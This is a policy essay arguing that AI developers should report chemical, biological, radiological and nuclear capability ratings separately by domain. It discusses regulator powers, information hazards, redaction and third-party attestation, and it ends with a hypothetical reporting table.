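When a filing says only that a model reached a CBRN threshold, most officials would probably assume the risk is biological. If the model had instead reached the threshold in chemistry, a health department acting on that assumption could spend its first weeks reviewing the wrong countermeasures. Energy officials might also use scarce experts to investigate a nuclear risk that the developer never found. Adding a clause to the filing, such as "because of its chemical capabilities", would prevent both mistakes.

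### Can regulators simply demand more detail?

Defenders of a single rating can fairly reply that a regulator can ask about chemical weapons after receiving a filing, and that a developer shouldn't have to anticipate every question.

This is a good argument in the EU. The Code already requires developers to include all relevant results in the Model Report, so the one-sentence filing above would clearly not comply. Developers must also keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least 10 years after release and hand them over on request. If they refuse or give an incomplete answer, the Commission can fine them or evaluate the model itself.

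The argument is much weaker in California. The provisions on frameworks and reports don't give the Office of Emergency Services a general power to ask follow-up questions. The Attorney General could investigate a suspected violation, but a summary can combine two domains without breaking the law. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute depend on developers' cooperation, and a developer can decline a test or limit it to biology.

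Even in the EU, a regulator needs time to find out what a developer tested. Suppose a developer sends an interim report on release day and the full Model Report 15 business days later. The AI Office then takes 10 business days to read it and notice that every test is biological, and gives the developer another 10 to explain. The explanation would arrive seven weeks after release. If nobody had tested chemistry, an evaluation of 20 business days would bring the total to 11 weeks, not counting the time to find qualified chemists.

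Anthropic released Opus 5 eight weeks after Opus 4.8. At that pace, the AI Office could get its first chemical result for one model after a stronger one was on sale, though the office could act faster in an emergency. The result would arrive too late to inform the original release, but it would still be useful as a baseline for the next model.

Knowing what to ask is harder for regulators, because a missing chemical test is easy to overlook in a long report full of biological results, particularly when the conclusion mentions both domains. The experts who led work on the Code's safety chapter warned in 2025 that the AI Office seemed to lack the capacity to follow developments at the frontier, and they supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people. Some of them would need to know enough chemistry to recognise when evidence was missing.

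If the Commission asks for "all CBRN evaluations", a developer that tested only biology can answer completely and truthfully by sending only its biology results. A better request would require the developer to list its tests for each of the four domains or state that it ran none. Article 91 appears to allow this, since the Commission needs the information to judge whether a developer has assessed all of a listed risk. The Commission could send the same request to every provider, so it would not have to guess in advance whose chemistry results were missing.

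## Arguments for a single rating and ways to report by domain

If a regulator asks a developer to list its tests for each weapon domain separately, the developer may fairly ask why one rating isn't enough. Developers rarely explain why they combine domains, so readers have to work out most of the reasons themselves. The case for a single rating is stronger than it first looks, particularly on secrecy and cost.

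### One rating, one set of protections

The simplest argument has three premises:

1. A rating exists to decide whether a developer must switch on stronger protections.
2. The protections are the same whichever domain made them necessary.
3. Information that can't change this decision doesn't belong in the rating.

If a model gets the same protections whichever domain was responsible, the developer doesn't have to name the domain. Anthropic's policy works roughly this way, since any model that crosses CB-1 gets the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic doesn't argue in the policy that the domain is unimportant.

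Many of the ASL-3 protections work the same way for every domain. Security against theft covers the whole model, and so do the bounties Anthropic pays to people who find ways around its safeguards. A single trigger is also faster, because a developer that had to determine which domain was responsible before acting might delay urgent protections.

Filters are different because they look for particular content. Constantin describes the filters that Anthropic left off for its contractors as targeting biological weapons. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* adds that the company applied tighter rules to a wider range of biology questions as its models improved. Anthropic's planned response to a model that crosses CB-2 also depends on identifying the most likely routes to a novel weapon, so the company would have to know whether those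 routes are chemical or biological.

Developers also use ratings for more than triggering protections. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from very low to low but not negligible after discovering the gap in its biological filters. The increase may have been right for chemical weapons, since Anthropic thought that similar undiscovered problems had become more likely. Some contractors had also separately obtained a key to Claude Mythos Preview, which presumably let them ask about chemistry as well as biology. But readers can't tell from the joint estimate how much of the increase applies to each domain.

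If the response is the same whichever weapon domain raises the risk, knowing the domain can't change the decision. This justifies having a single trigger, but a developer can have one and still name the domain that set it off. Outside reviewers and health officials need that information to know where to focus.

### Helping attackers, and nuclear secrecy

An information hazard is true information that someone could use to cause harm. An attention hazard arises when publicity draws people to a dangerous idea they might have overlooked. McCaslin and colleagues accept that publishing details of dangerous-capability tests can create both hazards, and recommend omitting them where necessary. Anthropic allows redactions in its Risk Reports to protect public safety and to comply with national security restrictions or export controls.

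Neither source concludes that developers should merge the domains. Someone who wanted to defend a single rating on these grounds would have to go further and argue that:

- a table of levels by domain shows attackers which kind of weapon a model could help them with most
- attackers gain more from the table than reviewers and officials do
- governments may classify nuclear results, so publishing a complete table could be illegal
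- a combined rating avoids these problems

An attacker would probably learn little from a rating for each domain. The ratings contain no methods, and anyone with access to the model can test its abilities by asking it questions. Developers also publish much of this information already. Anthropic has said publicly that older models such as Claude Opus 4 couldn't meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, as The Indian Express reports, and that newer ones can handle far more complex science. An attacker can easily infer that newer models are more useful in biology. A separate chemical rating would add new information, but it would be just as coarse.

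The hazard is more serious when a model has a strong capability and weak safeguards in the same domain. If a developer announced that a model was High in chemistry while its filters covered only biology, attackers would know what to try. Security researchers who find a software flaw normally tell the company privately and publish after it has had time to fix the problem. A developer could likewise hold back a chemical result until its chemical filters worked. This hazard would justify delaying that row of results, but not omitting it permanently.

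Whether attackers gain more from the table than officials depends on how detailed it is. A health department can use the word "chemical" to decide which plans to review, while an attacker can do little with it. A list of the exact steps a model handles well would be far more useful to the attacker. So the developer should report each domain separately but limit the detail within it.

Government classification is an obstacle to reporting only the nuclear results and perhaps some radiological ones, so it gives no reason to combine chemical and biological results. A combined rating also doesn't reliably conceal the nuclear result. If the rating is the highest level in any of the four tested domains, a rating of Low reveals that the nuclear level is Low. If a developer publishes Low for the other three domains and High overall, readers can infer that the nuclear level is High. A developer with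 a classified result should therefore calculate its public rating without that result and say so, if the government allows it to.

### Ways to handle sensitive results

McCaslin and colleagues recommend attestation for details that are too sensitive to publish. The developer gives the details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that party in its model report. For a chemical result, the institute could confirm that qualified chemists ran the tests and that the results support the published level. The statement would have to name the domain, because readers couldn't tell which domain a general assurance about "CBRN testing" applied to, just as they can't with a joint rating.

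METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show how much the terms of access matter, although the reviews cover sabotage, misalignment and automated research rather than weapons. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and promised to update its review if later changes to the public version materially affected its opinions. A reviewer who attests to a report on weapons should make a similar promise, since the developer could otherwise change the report after the reviewer had approved it.

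For its review of automated research in the February Risk Report, METR saw five passages left out of the public version. It also saw a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark every conclusion that drew on non-public evidence, so readers could see which ones they could not fully check for themselves.

Access was narrower for the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report, and they call their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they didn't change their conclusions during the publication process. The veto still weakens this kind of attestation, because readers may never hear about a review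 that a company blocked. METR expects different terms in future, following an announcement by Anthropic about independent evaluators.

Another option is to publish a redacted report and give reviewers a fuller one. In the contents list of its February Risk Report, Anthropic labels one appendix only as redacted, so readers can't tell whether it concerns weapons. In August, Anthropic included a section on the scope and transparency of redactions among the changes to its policy. Under the version in force since July, it can also redact material to protect intellectual property or privacy. It discloses that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, but warns that many justifications will be very general.

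Under this rule, a developer that reported results in a table by domain could black out the chemical result, but readers would still see that the result existed, which a joint rating would not show them.

In a full external review under the same policy, Anthropic may withhold from reviewers only what it must to obey the law or preserve its legal rights. It asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. They also judge whether the public redactions are reasonable and whether any redaction matters to a disagreement with the company. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish freely, which is clearly better than a veto over what they publish. Anthropic may also divide the report between reviewers by expertise, so it could give the chemical evidence to chemists.

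The policy doesn't guarantee any of this for weapons. It requires a full review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A heavily redacted chapter about a model that had crossed CB-2 wouldn't trigger a full review unless Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust asked for one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the added transparency of Risk Reports but notes that they still largely rely on self-reporting.

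A developer could also give the regulator a confidential annex containing the full table, test transcripts and an account of which steps the model handles well. In the EU, most of this already belongs in the Model Report, so the main extra work would be sorting it by domain. But more people would hold dangerous material, and the public would have to trust the regulator to interpret it.

An annex wouldn't solve the nuclear problem everywhere. For example, an American developer probably couldn't send classified results to the AI Office in Brussels. It could arrange the assessment with the US Department of Energy and, if the department agreed, tell the AI Office only that it had taken place.

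### Overlapping domains

A third argument for a joint rating, which none of these sources makes, is that the domains overlap too much to rate separately. Toxins fall between chemistry and biology. Chemists and biologists share many laboratory skills, and a model with good scientific judgement could help with both kinds of weapon. If a developer can't separate the domains cleanly, two ratings would be more precise than the evidence supports.

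People who write about these risks tend to treat biological and chemical weapons as one domain. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi titles the weapons section of his commentary "Biological and Technically Also Chemical Weapons Production". Anthropic wrote in its February report that Claude Opus 4.6 had high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge and that an older model was weaker "in this domain", using the singular for both subjects.

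Toxins fall between chemical and biological weapons, so a developer can count them as biological or give them their own row, as long as it states which. These few borderline agents don't make it hard to classify clear cases such as nerve agents and viruses.

Shared skills mean that a model's chemistry and biology scores will usually rise together, but "usually" leaves room for many exceptions. Suppose the two scores follow a joint normal distribution across models, with a correlation of 0.8, and each domain's threshold is at the median. The share of models above the threshold in one domain and below it in the other is then:

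arccos(0.8) / π ≈ 0.20

Even with this strong link, one model in five would cross the threshold in one domain but not the other. At a correlation of 0.9, about one in seven would. These figures are only illustrative, because the real thresholds aren't at the median and nobody has published the real correlation. But they show that two closely related scores can still often fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

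The strongest part of the argument for a single rating is the concern about false precision. thezvi doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions in Anthropic's report, and dividing a vague scale by domain would give readers several vague labels instead of one. But a joint label is no more precise, because it can use the same word for a long series of biology tests and the opinions of three chemists. A developer can reduce the vagueness by defining each level and stating its confidence for each domain. Where the evidence is too thin to choose a level, it should write "not determined".

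### Scarce experts

One argument for a single rating is that expert time is scarce. Few people are qualified to test a model for help with chemical weapons, and even fewer can judge nuclear results. Developers release new models every few weeks, and many are no stronger than ones that experts have already examined. Requiring results in every domain for every release would therefore waste time that experts could spend on stronger models, and might make the important tests worse.

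Anthropic already limits its most expensive tests for similar reasons. McCaslin and colleagues also report that company teams and outside evaluators often work under intense time pressure, which makes errors more likely. Neither gives this as a reason for publishing only one rating.

The premises are mostly true, but they concern testing, and a developer can report by domain without running another test. If it relied on an earlier model's chemical results, it can write "inferred" and name the model. If it has no evidence for a domain, it can write "not assessed". Filling in these entries might take a few hours, because the people who made the decision should already know what they based it on.

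Better testing also doesn't require testing every release. Suppose a developer releases eight models a year, three of which advance the frontier, and each round of chemical red-teaming takes ten chemists three days. Testing all eight would take 240 expert-days, while testing the three frontier models and one of the other five, to check the inferences made about them, would take 120.

Anthropic's policy already allows one analysis to cover a group of similar models if the company justifies the grouping. METR (2026) reached a related conclusion in its June progress report, that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising than assessments of a single model at release. METR was discussing misalignment, where much depends on how a company uses and monitors its models. Chemical capability depends more on the individual model, so a developer should still order new tests when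 a model is clearly stronger.

A more practical objection is that developers might fill the space with a weak inference because "not assessed" looks bad. Requiring them to name their evidence would discourage this, and reviewers could challenge the inference. GovAI similarly argues that, in safety policies, being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow.

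### Four formats

A developer can choose between at least four formats, which differ in how much they reveal and what they cost.

| Format | What it reveals | What it leaves out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating alone | The highest level in any domain | The responsible domain, the other levels and any missing tests | Almost none |
| Rating with the responsible domain named | Where the model reached that level | How close the other domains are, and any missing tests | One extra clause |
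| Table by domain | Level, type of finding, distance from the threshold and confidence | Sensitive test details | A few hours of expert time and some added information hazard |
| Full table for the regulator, short public version | Everything to the regulator, and as much to the public as the short version contains | For the public, most of the evidence | Secure handling, and specialists at the regulator |

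Naming the domain responsible for a rating gives readers much more information with little added disclosure. A rating of High fits 65 combinations of domain levels. That number falls to 27 if the developer says that biology is High without ruling out the others, and to 8 if it says that only biology is High. A table listing the level for each domain narrows it to one.

Naming the responsible domain still wouldn't show that chemistry was just below the threshold, so a table by domain is the best default for a system card, with sensitive details in an annex for regulators and reviewers. Naming the domain is a sensible minimum for a developer that can't produce a table. The fourth format is useful for the most sensitive findings, but its short public version should still name the responsible domain, or the public would learn no more than from a rating alone.

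### A completed table

The following table describes a hypothetical model. The threshold is the start of the High level, and the developer uses the highest published level as the model's overall rating.

| Domain | Level | Direct or inferred finding | Distance from the threshold | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Medium | Direct: ten chemists red-teamed this model | Near: two of the ten judged its help to be at the threshold | Low |
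| Biological | High | Direct: automated tests, red-teaming and an uplift trial | Above, on all three kinds of evidence | High |
| Radiological | Low | Inferred: specialists examined an earlier model, and this one did no better on general physics and engineering tests | Far: obtaining material remains the main obstacle | Moderate |
| Nuclear | Withheld | Direct: a government laboratory tested this model | Withheld | Withheld |

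The overall rating is High. Biology alone is enough for that rating, so readers can't infer the nuclear result from the overall rating. If biology had been Medium, the developer would have had to state that the overall rating excluded the nuclear domain, because otherwise readers could have inferred that the nuclear level wasn't High.

In a press release, the developer could summarize the table in two sentences: "The model is rated High because of its biological capabilities. Its chemical capabilities are near the threshold, its radiological level is inferred to be low, and the nuclear result is withheld."

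The chemical row deserves the most attention before the next release. Two chemists out of ten is 20%, but the panel is so small that the 95% confidence interval for the share of all qualified chemists who would agree with them runs from about 3% to 56%. If the developer recruited 30 chemists and six took the same view, the interval would narrow to roughly 8% to 39%. The developer could then state the distance from the threshold with more confidence, even if the level stayed at Medium.
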